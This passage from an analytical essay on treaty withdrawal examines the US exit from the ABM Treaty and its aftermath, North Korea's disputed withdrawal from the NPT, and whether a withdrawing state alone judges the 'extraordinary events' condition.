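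The developments cited in the note are weak candidates for extraordinary events. The note contains no names and no dates after 1991, and most of it concerns a gradual development over nearly thirty years. The nearest thing to a single event is the recent demonstration it mentions, presumably the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attackers used hijacked airliners, which showed that they were willing to kill thousands of Americans but not that they had a missile or a nuclear weapon.

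The link to the treaty's subject matter is stronger, but it depends almost entirely on the spread of long-range missiles, because the treaty concerned defences against them. A terrorist group without missiles has much less to do with it. The end of the Soviet Union was probably the change most closely related to the treaty, since it removed the adversary with whom the United States had made it. But better relations with Moscow could hardly have jeopardized American interests, and the administration didn't claim that they had.

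The clause also requires that the events "have jeopardized" a party's supreme interests. The administration repeated those words in the last paragraph of its withdrawal notice, but its reasoning was in the present tense and described a danger it expected to grow, from states that were still developing their missiles. The NPT's drafters had left out Brazil's wording on feared events, which counts against reading the shared formula to cover such a danger, although the ABM Treaty was negotiated separately.

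The argument was about how likely a nuclear attack on American territory was, since nobody seriously disputed that one would affect the country's supreme interests. Boese reports that two Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Joseph Biden, cited the Joint Chiefs of Staff's view that a long-range missile attack was the least likely threat to American security. Biden also doubted that the threats the administration usually cited met the treaty's test. He thought this would make a "nice legal argument" but was not sure it could stop the president.

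The administration concluded that the United States must develop, test and deploy ABM systems to defend its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. The treaty restricted the development, testing and deployment of these systems. The withdrawal clause does not require a party to show that the treaty prevents it from responding to the danger. The administration added that argument, and without it the withdrawal note would not explain how leaving the treaty could make the country safer.

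### Did the administration present a technical choice as an extraordinary event?

In public, Bush relied mainly on that last step. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he said that the treaty "hinders" the government's ability to develop protection against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states", the American term for hostile governments such as those of North Korea and Iran. He mentioned 11 September, which the State Department's note had not, and he never used the words "extraordinary events" or "supreme interests".

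The treaty's hindrance of missile defence was not an extraordinary event, because the treaty was designed to hinder it and had done so since 1972. Both governments knew when they signed it that they might later want what they were giving up. A critic could therefore say that the treaty's limits had begun to restrict the United States' own development programme, and that it presented its wish to continue the programme as a response to events abroad.

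The order of events supports this charge. In 1999, Bush proposed eliminating the treaty, and before the attacks of September 2001 his officials were already seeking a joint exit and talking openly of a unilateral one. The attacks may have made the decision easier to defend, but they cannot have been its origin. Levin and Biden also argued that the treaty did not yet constrain any testing that the country needed. If they were right, the treaty did not urgently conflict with American security in December 2001, though the administration could foresee a conflict.

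The administration could reasonably reply that the events it relied on were other countries' weapons programmes, which the United States had neither chosen nor controlled. A government that already dislikes a treaty may still be right that the danger has grown. The clause does not require the events to be unforeseen, and it leaves the judgement to the withdrawing party. Defences also take years to develop, so a government that waited until an enemy had a working missile might withdraw too late to do anything useful.

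Putin dismissed the danger, telling the *Financial Times* that neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic ballistic missiles or were ever likely to have them. He was wrong about North Korea, which tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, so the administration's fear was reasonable at least in that case.

It is much harder to identify an extraordinary change in the missile threat by December 2001. If the slow spread of a technology counts as an extraordinary event, a party to a long-lasting arms treaty will nearly always have one to cite, and the date of its withdrawal will depend largely on when its own weapons programme is ready.

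### Russia's reply and the end of START II

Putin responded the same day in a statement that Russia's ambassador to the United Nations sent to the secretary-general (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). Putin acknowledged that the treaty gave each party the right to leave in exceptional circumstances and said that the decision had not come as a surprise. He called it mistaken but said he was confident that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had an effective means of overcoming missile defences.

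He told the *Financial Times* that the American reasons were "unconvincing", but he did not call the withdrawal unlawful. Kirgis suggested that if Russia acquiesced in the justification, the American grounds might become a precedent for leaving other arms control treaties with similar clauses. Russia accepted the withdrawal but rejected the reasons for it, so the precedent is better evidence that a party can leave on such grounds without a legal challenge than that the grounds were good enough. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, worried about the example this set and asked why other countries should abide by international agreements if one country did not.

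Other governments reacted even more mildly, although the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution in favour of preserving the treaty on 29 November, by 82 votes to 5 with 62 abstentions. After the announcement, China said only that it hoped Washington would consider the majority's opinion, and American allies barely criticised the decision in public. A European diplomatic source told Boese's magazine that this reflected resignation more than support.

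Russia had earlier threatened a much stronger reaction. In March 2001 Putin compared the treaty to an axle to which many other security agreements were attached, and Russian officials warned that more than thirty agreements might fall with it. Only START II, a 1993 US–Russian treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, fell at once.

The Russian parliament had already specified, in its April 2000 law ratifying START II, extraordinary events that would give Russia the right to withdraw from that treaty. According to Russian Life, one of them was an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or a breach of it. Russia thus defined on its own, in domestic law, the kind of trigger that the negotiators of 1963 had left undefined. It also warned the United States in advance that Russia could withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty, but this did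 not change the American decision.

Russia did not need to invoke this provision, because START II had never entered into force. Russia had also made its ratification conditional on a set of 1997 agreements about the ABM Treaty, and the United States declined to ratify those agreements. On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, the Russian foreign ministry declared that the conditions for START II no longer existed and that Russia was no longer bound by a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Russia could then keep and build land-based missiles with several warheads each, within the limits of START I.

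By then the two governments had already signed the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002, less than six months after the American notice. Putin had asked for a legal agreement on warhead cuts, and the treaty committed each side to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012. It left out the supreme-interests condition, so either party could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. The two governments put the condition back in New START in 2010.

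### Could the president withdraw without Congress?

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to enter a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. Bush did not ask either house of Congress to approve the withdrawal. Bates's judgment in the resulting lawsuit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, describes what Bush's opponents tried.

On 6 June 2002 Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution urging the president to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against the ruling. In the Senate, an objection blocked a similar resolution by Russ Feingold. On 11 June, two days before the treaty was due to end, Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued Bush. They argued that the Constitution makes both treaties and Acts of Congress the supreme law of the land, so a president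 cannot end a treaty alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone. The government relied on the president's power over foreign relations and on two centuries of practice.

Judge John Bates dismissed the case on 30 December 2002 without deciding who was right. He held that the members lacked standing to sue under *Raines v. Byrd*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, because they had suffered no personal injury. Any injury was to Congress as an institution, and neither house had authorised them to act for it. He also held that ending a treaty was a political question, which the courts should leave to the president and Congress.

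His second ground followed the opinion of four of the nine justices in *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court had also ordered that case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Justice Powell, for example, thought courts could decide such a dispute once Congress had formally confronted the president.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court in *Goldwater* sided with Carter partly because the Taiwan treaty's termination clause was "without conditions". The ABM Treaty's clause did have a condition, but neither court explored this difference. Someone in the American government had to decide whether that condition was met, and one could argue that Congress should take part in the decision. The House members did not base their suit on this argument, and Bates did not examine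 whether the events were extraordinary.

The judge considered the practical consequences of a ruling against the president. Russia might already have acted on the American notice, and the members of Congress had waited almost the full six months before suing. Congress could also put pressure on Bush in other ways, by refusing to pay for missile defences, prohibiting their deployment by law, holding up his nominees or, as a last resort, impeaching him. The members decided in January 2003 not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the courts had still not settled the constitutional question.

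### What followed the exit

For two decades after leaving the treaty, the United States built only a small missile defence. In January 2025 it had 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, according to NY1 (2025), a New York news channel. That was within the treaty's limit of 100, but the treaty banned a nationwide defence of any size. In an executive order that month, the White House (2025) complained that official policy since 2002 had gone little further than staying ahead of rogue nations.

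Russia later described the exit as much more damaging than Putin had in 2001. In March 2018 he announced several new nuclear weapons, including the multiple-warhead Sarmat missile, the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle, an undersea drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Reif, 2018, *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*). He justified them largely by the American withdrawal and American missile defences. *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes him as saying that Russia had worked on new weapons "intensively" since the withdrawal.

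His two statements are not quite contradictory. Reif notes that American defences were too limited to stop Russia's arsenal, but that Russia feared what they might become when combined with American nuclear and conventional forces. Still, Putin made the speech while campaigning for re-election, when blaming Washington was convenient. Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, said that the weapons did not change the strategic balance.

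Of Russia's new weapons, the Sarmat has the clearest link to the American withdrawal, which helped end START II. That treaty would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, such as the Sarmat. For the other weapons, it is hard to separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of other problems between the two countries.

In October 2026, Putin was still arguing that the United States, not Russia, had left the agreements restraining the arms race (RIA Novosti, *Россия не вышла из соглашения по сдерживанию гонки вооружений, заявил Путин*, 2026). The United States did leave the ABM Treaty and, in 2019, the INF Treaty, but Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023.

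The American programme has become far more ambitious. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missiles from major powers as well as rogue states, and the Pentagon is building a system called Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the plan that General Michael Guetlein, the programme's head, set out in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will use existing technology against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology.

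The Pentagon is also developing space-based interceptors, which Article V would have barred it from even testing. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

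The main obstacle to Golden Dome is now money. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (November 2026), a Pentagon official gives summer 2028 as the target for a first working capability. Senate appropriators supported the programme that month and proposed an extra $9.4 billion, but criticised the Pentagon for relying on one-off funding. Guetlein had warned in August that the programme was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it.

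## How did North Korea leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it in June, with one day of the notice period left. In January 2003 it announced that it would complete the withdrawal by serving only the remaining day. Most other governments thought it had to give a new three months' notice, which ended on 10 April 2003. The parties to the treaty have still not agreed on whether North Korea is a party.

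### The notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with nuclear power reactors. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took more than six years. In a later official defence of the country's conduct, the state news agency, KCNA (2003), blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea and on Team Spirit, a US–South Korean military exercise. The United States removed the weapons in 1991 and called off the exercise in January 1992. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement later that month.

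Inspectors began work in May 1992. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) reports that evidence from the declared site at Yongbyon led them to conclude that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The IAEA asked to take samples at two other places that it believed were nuclear waste sites. North Korea said they were military bases and refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors backed a "special inspection". The safeguards agreement gave the agency this power, but the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* reports that the agency had never used it before.

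North Korea answered on 12 March with a notice of withdrawal to the Security Council and the other parties. It cited two events: the resumption of Team Spirit by the United States and South Korea, and the Board's demand, which it called partial and based on "intelligence information fabricated by the United States".

Neither was a strong reason. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had both helped negotiate the NPT, point out that such exercises had often taken place without causing a withdrawal, and that the American nuclear weapons had already left South Korea. North Korea could reply that the exercise had stopped and then started again, which was at least a change. Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that bias among inspectors was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. That seems too strict, since Article III requires the inspections. A better objection is that North Korea had brought the demand on itself,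 because its declaration did not match what the inspectors found.

The three depositary governments (Russia, Britain and the United States) objected in a joint public statement on 1 April, which their ambassadors in Geneva forwarded in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General of the Conference* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993). The governments questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty, and recalled that they had given it security assurances as a non-nuclear party. They urged it to retract its notice but did not declare the notice invalid.

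The IAEA also referred the case to the Security Council. In *NPT Withdrawal*, Bunn and Rhinelander write that most of the Council's members, including four of the five permanent ones, seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. In May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to permit inspections but did not require it to, and North Korea refused.

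Direct talks with the United States achieved more, producing a joint statement on 11 June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

### Ten years with one day left

North Korea did not say it had revoked the notice, but claimed a "unique status" in which its safeguards agreement was also virtually suspended. It claimed that it only had to let inspectors confirm that nobody had diverted nuclear material since February 1993, for example by replacing tapes and batteries in the monitoring equipment. KCNA quotes an American official and the head of the IAEA as acknowledging this status in 1993 and 1994, but the IAEA's governing bodies rejected it. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, called the claim "legally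 untenable", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis as Pyongyang Vows To Avoid* (2003).

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without inspectors present, although the IAEA had said it needed to observe the unloading to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The United States seriously considered military action. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter in June helped defuse the crisis. The visit came a year after North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice, although Bunn and Timerbaev place it before the suspension.

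The Agreed Framework followed in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year until they were ready. North Korea also agreed to remain a party to the treaty (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). That promise is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal notice that was still pending and one day from taking effect.

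North Korea made no plutonium during the eight-year freeze, but the reactors fell far behind schedule. KCNA complained that the United States had promised them by 2003 and that builders had completed only basic site work. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea denied having said so.

The rest of the Agreed Framework then collapsed within two months. Kerr gives the sequence in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 14 November the American-led consortium building the reactors suspended the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities. Between 22 and 24 December it cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December.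 The IAEA's Board condemned these steps on 6 January 2003 and demanded that North Korea let the inspectors resume their work.

### One day or three months?

North Korea announced its withdrawal four days later. In the statement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, the government declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal it had suspended in 1993. It echoed the treaty by saying that its "supreme interests are most seriously threatened". It also declared itself free of its safeguards agreement, but said that it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons and that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would be peaceful. In a letter to the Security Council and the other parties, it gave the following day as the date of exit.

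North Korea counted all but one day of the three-month notice period as having passed in 1993, so by its count only one day remained. Bunn and Timerbaev count 89 days as having passed, treating three months as 90 days. By the calendar, 91 of 92 days had passed, which also leaves one day. ElBaradei said on 10 January 2003 that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. Under the two views, the withdrawal would take effect on different dates, and what North Korea did between those dates would have a different legal status.

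| | North Korea's calendar | Fresh-notice calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 12 March 1993 | 10 January 2003 |
| Time that counts | 12 March to 11 June 1993, plus one day in January 2003 | 10 January to 10 April 2003 |
| Withdrawal takes effect | 11 January 2003 | 10 April 2003 |
| IAEA Board reports non-compliance, 12 February 2003 | After withdrawal | During the notice period |
| Yongbyon reactor restarts, late February 2003 | Outside the treaty | Breach of safeguards |
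| First nuclear test, October 2006 | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty |

*North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) cites Article 26 of the safeguards agreement, which keeps the agreement in force as long as North Korea is a party to the NPT. The IAEA's Board therefore relied on the longer period when it voted on 12 February to report North Korea to the Security Council, by 31 to 0 with Russia and Cuba abstaining. *The crisis in North Korea* (Carlson, 2003) calls the three-month rule the "technicality" behind that vote. But the choice of withdrawal date affects only about three months of North Korea's conduct. It had refused the special inspection, cut the seals and expelled the inspectors before either date.

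Kirgis also suggested, without being certain, that the withdrawal took effect at once even though North Korea owed the other parties a new notice. On this reading, the three-month notice period is a promise by the departing state, and breaking it might not invalidate the withdrawal. A state that could show harm from the missing notice would then have a claim to reparation, at least in theory. This leaves the notice period with very little force, since a government in a hurry could ignore it and argue about compensation later.

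### Could North Korea restart the old notice?

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending one. North Korea's best argument is that a state free to cancel its notice must also be free to pause it. It could add that the United States had agreed to a joint statement recording the pause.

The opposing argument is stronger, and the 1993 notice had probably lapsed long before 2003, although no court has ruled on the point. The notice period exists to give the other parties time to react. If a state could stop the count on the last day and resume it whenever it liked, it could leave on one day's notice, even years later. The United States could not give up that protection on behalf of all the other parties. North Korea's 1994 promise to remain in the treaty also seems to have ended the withdrawal rather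 than interrupted it.

North Korea's claim that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained also weakened its case on the reasons for withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that if North Korea relied on its 1993 notice, it also had to rely on the events cited there, and a military exercise in 1993 could hardly justify leaving in 2003. North Korea had newer complaints, including President George W. Bush's description of it in January 2002 as part of an "axis of evil". A leaked Pentagon review listed it among the countries against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons, and a report that September discussed preemptive attacks on states developing weapons of mass destruction.

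These complaints had more to do with the treaty than Team Spirit did, because they concerned the possible use of nuclear weapons against a country that had promised not to acquire any. In 1993 the depositaries had cited their security assurances as a reason for North Korea to stay. By 2003 North Korea could argue that the American assurance had lost much of its value. Kerr points out that the Pentagon review did not mention pre-emptive nuclear strikes, so KCNA overstated the threat, but the complaint had some basis.

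North Korea could have cited these events in a new notice and waited until April, which would have strengthened its case on both the dates and the reasons. Instead, it relied on the old notice for the date and on the new events for much of its argument. Bunn and Rhinelander suggest that it was in a hurry to avoid the IAEA's demands for inspection.

Notice also had to reach "all other Parties" and the Security Council. du Preez and Potter record that North Korea addressed its letter of 10 January to both the Council's French presidency and the states parties. A government that never received its copy could complain about the procedure but could hardly claim to have been unaware, since the announcement was on the news and governments from Tokyo to London responded the same day. If Kirgis is right that late notice does not invalidate a withdrawal, a missing copy presumably doesn't either.

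North Korea had violated the treaty, but Article X does not bar a state in breach from withdrawing. A general principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong would still count heavily against North Korea, since one of the extraordinary events it originally cited was an inspection that its own conduct had prompted. In 2004 Germany asked the other parties to agree that a state in breach could not withdraw, one of several reforms that governments proposed because of this case. Germany would have had less reason to ask if the existing text had already settled the point.

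A committee of the New York County Lawyers' Association (2007) concluded that North Korea's treaty obligations had ended by April 2003 at the latest and that its 2006 nuclear test broke no international obligation. The committee based the April date partly on the Vienna Convention's procedure for objections, which probably did not apply. However, Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty leads to the same date if North Korea was entitled to leave.

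### What other governments did

Many governments first reacted as if North Korea had not yet withdrawn. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, deplored North Korea's "stated intention" to leave. The Russian foreign ministry also spoke of an intention, and Japan asked North Korea to take back its decision. China expressed concern. France condemned the decision and wanted the Security Council to deal with it.

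The Council moved slowly. On 19 February it passed the IAEA's report to a group of experts, and one diplomat said members were studying the matter because they had never seen one like it. Russia and China argued that pressure would hinder talks between North Korea and the United States. The United States said it was not seeking sanctions for the time being.

North Korea also found some support for treating the withdrawal as complete. At a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 116 mostly developing countries, North Korean delegates reportedly persuaded the other members to drop a call for the country to reverse its decision. In their final declaration of 25 February, the members said instead that the NPT parties among them "noted the withdrawal".

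The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the three months ran out. Three days earlier, North Korea had called the argument over the date "meaningless" because it considered its withdrawal already in effect. The United States wanted a public statement criticising North Korea, but China blocked it with strong Russian support. The Council's president told reporters only that members had "expressed their concern".

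On 10 April Japan's chief cabinet secretary said he saw no international consensus that North Korea had withdrawn. An IAEA official told Reuters that only the treaty's members could decide whether it had, and that they met once every five years. According to du Preez and Potter, most observers took 10 April as the date of exit, but the depositaries had issued no statement saying so.

Diplomacy then moved to talks among North and South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. The talks soon stalled over the light-water reactors and American financial measures, and in October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until after this test, more than three years after the withdrawal. It did so in Resolution 1718, which condemned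 the test and was adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding measures.

### In or out?

The parties have deliberately avoided settling North Korea's status. At the 2005 Review Conference, the chair set the country's nameplate aside so that nobody had to decide whether it belonged on the table. UN documents continued to list North Korea as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain. Legal writers are sometimes more definite. The reference entry *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* counts North Korea among the states outside the treaty, with India, Israel and Pakistan.

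The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this caution. If the parties do not recognise the withdrawal and North Korea returns, there would be no official withdrawal to serve as a precedent. Recognising it would also force the parties to choose between two responses. They could do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, or they could punish a state for using a right that Article X grants. Recognition would also create a new kind of nuclear power, a state that had promised as an NPT party not to acquire nuclear weapons.

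The silence about North Korea's status also has drawbacks. North Korea can offer to return to the treaty as a concession in negotiations, even though it would only be resuming its existing obligations if it never validly left. It stays away from the treaty meetings, but Peace Depot (2024), a disarmament group, notes that the other parties still discuss it there, both as a regional problem and as the main example of withdrawal under Article X.

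In May 2026, during the treaty's eleventh Review Conference, North Korea's UN envoy, Kim Song, said that the NPT would not bind his country "under any circumstances whatsoever", as the Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported. DPA's *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) quotes Kim as saying that the country had gained nuclear weapons "through the legal channels". The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, apparently because of a dispute between the United States and Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

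### How much did the clause matter?

On the day North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, a *Financial Times* journalist asked the State Department what practical difference it made. The spokesman, Philip Reeker, called the withdrawal provocative and said it would isolate North Korea further, but he named no practical effect. The withdrawal changed little in practice because the inspectors had already been gone for ten days. Bunn and Rhinelander date their expulsion after the announcement, but Kerr's chronology shows that it came before.

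North Korea also did not need to leave the treaty to develop the means to make a bomb. By the early 1980s it had trained scientists and its own uranium, and by the mid-1980s it was running a small reactor at Yongbyon that it had built itself from a published British design. The CIA believed that North Korea had produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons, and American officials dated that production to before the 1994 freeze, when the country was a party to the treaty. North Korea had also refused inspections while it was a party. A former adviser to President Clinton told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the 2003 withdrawal was a reaction to IAEA demands that could have exposed the weapons programme.

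Without a withdrawal clause, North Korea would probably still have built nuclear weapons, either in open breach of the treaty or under another legal theory. Since withdrawing, it has tested six nuclear weapons and may possess dozens of warheads, according to Euronews (2026).

The clause gave North Korea a respectable legal argument. If the withdrawal was valid, it ended the country's duty to accept inspections, and the weapons it built afterwards did not violate the NPT. A government that tested a bomb while still a party would have had no such defence. The argument also made it harder for other states to agree on a response, because those that preferred to negotiate did not have to treat the withdrawal as a violation that required punishment. Ahlström found that the withdrawal itself had no negative consequences for North Korea, and that having to explain its reasons did not restrain it.

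The notice period was useful to both sides in 1993. North Korea used the deadline to draw the United States into talks, and the United States had three months to find a settlement. The talks led to the Agreed Framework and a freeze on plutonium production that lasted until 2002. This was roughly what the NPT's American drafters had hoped a notice period would achieve. By other governments' count, the notice period in 2003 also lasted three months, but the Security Council could not agree on even a statement before it ended.

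## Who decides whether the condition has been met?

The withdrawing state decides first, and the NPT creates no court or committee that can overrule it. Lawyers disagree about whether the state's decision is final. Some read "if it decides" to mean that the condition is met whenever the state honestly concludes that it is. Others think that the clause limits which reasons are valid and that other governments and the Security Council may assess them, so a state without a valid reason has no right to leave. The dispute now matters most for Iran, which has repeatedly threatened to leave since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025.

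### The state as sole judge

In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012), Joyner bases the first reading mainly on the clause's wording. Article X describes withdrawal as a "right" of each party. The words "if it decides" come before every part of the test, so Joyner argues that they govern all of it, including whether the events relate to the treaty. The state's statement need only list the events it "regards as" having jeopardized its interests. In *Going, Going, Gone?* (2021), Evans adds that the treaty has no procedure for reviewing a state's reasons. The drafters knew how to write one, since the 1962 test ban draft had included a conference for that purpose.

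Joyner and Evans also cite the drafting record in support of self-judgment. They overstate that support in finding no objection there, because Egypt told the Geneva committee that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion. But the committee did not adopt Egypt's conditions, which on balance supports their case.

The United States has taken the same view since North Korea left. At the 2005 Review Conference its delegate called withdrawal a "sovereign right". In a 2007 working paper that Evans quotes, the American government said the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if other states find the reasons frivolous.

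Joyner also relies on the American exit from the ABM Treaty as state practice. He writes that no state, including Russia, questioned the objective validity of the American reasons. Putin called the decision mistaken but accepted that the treaty allowed the United States to leave. Evans cites a similar finding by two other lawyers, den Dekker and Coppen, that no state has challenged the legality of North Korea's grounds. The three depositaries came close to doing so in 1993, when they publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty.

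The weakest premise in this argument is that silence amounts to agreement about the law. A government may think a withdrawal is unlawful but keep quiet because it wants to negotiate or may want to use the same clause later. Bunn and Timerbaev also reject the comparison with the ABM Treaty, because it did not require notice to the Security Council and so implied no role for the Council.

The first reading can also go too far. Evans reports Coppen's argument that a state may use Article X simply because it feels that the treaty no longer serves its best interests. If that were right, the drafters would not have needed to mention extraordinary events, and lawyers normally try to avoid interpretations that make part of a provision redundant.

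### The condition as a real limit

The Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw from a treaty "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty". Bunn and Timerbaev argue that because Article X contains a condition, a state that doesn't meet it is not acting in conformity with the treaty. They call the standard fairly high and think North Korea failed to meet it in both 1993 and 2003.

Bunn and Timerbaev's main evidence is that the NPT's drafters added requirements to the 1963 clause for notice to the Security Council and a statement of events. These additions must have had a purpose, and Bunn and Timerbaev think it was to let others compare the withdrawing state's reasons with the standard. They quote the Soviet delegate, Roshchin, who told the Geneva committee in March 1968 that receiving reasons directly from the withdrawing state would help the Council "to fulfill its functions more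 effectively".

This argument does not show that a duty to give reasons creates a power to reject them. Governments often have to explain decisions that nobody else can reverse. Roshchin was speaking about the Council's existing work of keeping the peace, which it can do without ruling on Article X. The American delegation had also said that the additions would slow a hasty withdrawal without changing the basic right.

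Bunn and Timerbaev have some authority as negotiators of the treaty, but they were writing in 2005, nearly forty years after the events, to persuade the Council to act. Their account of the texts is also inconsistent. At one point they say the 1963 clause required a statement of reasons, although their argument depends on the fact that it did not.

A more modest version of the second reading would let the withdrawing state decide whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, because it knows those interests best. Other governments could still dispute whether the event is related to nuclear weapons, which they can judge equally well. This would give the words "related to the subject matter" some effect. The difficulty is that "if it decides that" grammatically applies to both parts of the sentence.

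The text better supports the first reading, but the two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Joyner accepts that other states and the Council may question or criticise a withdrawing state's decision, and denies only that they can veto or overrule it. Bunn and Timerbaev look to the Council for a remedy, and do not argue that North Korea's poor reasons automatically kept it in the treaty.

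### What good faith adds

Even on the first reading, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to perform its treaties in good faith. Joyner takes this to mean that a withdrawal must be sincere and free of "pretext or subterfuge". The test is whether the government is honest, so one that exaggerates a threat out of fear may pass, while one that invents a threat to hide a weapons programme fails.

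The duty of good faith is hard to enforce because the evidence of a government's motives is usually in its own files. Den Dekker and Coppen, whom Evans quotes, think that good faith supplies "no more than minor 'objectivity'". Evans sees its value as mostly political. A state is more likely to persuade others if it points to a past event it could reasonably regard as a threat than if it offers feeble excuses before starting work on a bomb.

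Good faith also doesn't settle whether a withdrawal is valid when the statement of events is thin or incomplete. Kirgis suggested that breaching the timing requirement for notice does not invalidate a withdrawal. The Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada extends this to the whole notice, and Joyner follows him. Asada compares the notice requirements with Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires a state using force in self-defence to report to the Security Council. States often fail to report, but this alone does not turn self-defence into aggression.

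### What the Security Council can do with a notice

The veto applies to some of the Council's options but not others. Under the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and no permanent member can veto it. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but a permanent member can block it by voting against it.

| Step | Support needed | Can a permanent member block it? | Legal effect |
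|---|---|---|---|
| Put the notice on the agenda and discuss it | Nine votes | No | None |
| Issue a statement in the Council's name | Agreement of all members | Yes, and so can any other member | None |
| Criticise the reasons in a resolution, or ask the state to reconsider | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Political pressure |
| Impose duties or sanctions under Chapter VII | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Binding on the state |

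The Security Council can therefore always discuss a withdrawal. In 1993 it went further and asked North Korea, in Resolution 825, to reconsider withdrawing, but as Evans notes, it did not say whether North Korea's reasons met the condition for withdrawal. In April 2003 it only expressed concern.

Under Chapter VII of the Charter, once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it may order a state to do something, impose sanctions or authorise force. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that it could use these powers to delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it, and that it could still act after the three-month notice period ends. They also point out that in 1992 the leaders of the Council's members declared the spread of nuclear weapons a threat to international peace and security. That declaration would make it easier to justify a finding against a particular state,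 though the Council would still have to vote for one.

The Council has no power under Article X or the Charter to void a withdrawal because the reasons are bad. Under the Charter, it acts on the danger, however good or bad the explanation is. It would have a much stronger case for acting against a country that was a month from building a bomb, even if that country had an excellent reason for leaving, than against one that left for a silly reason but had no nuclear industry and threatened nobody.

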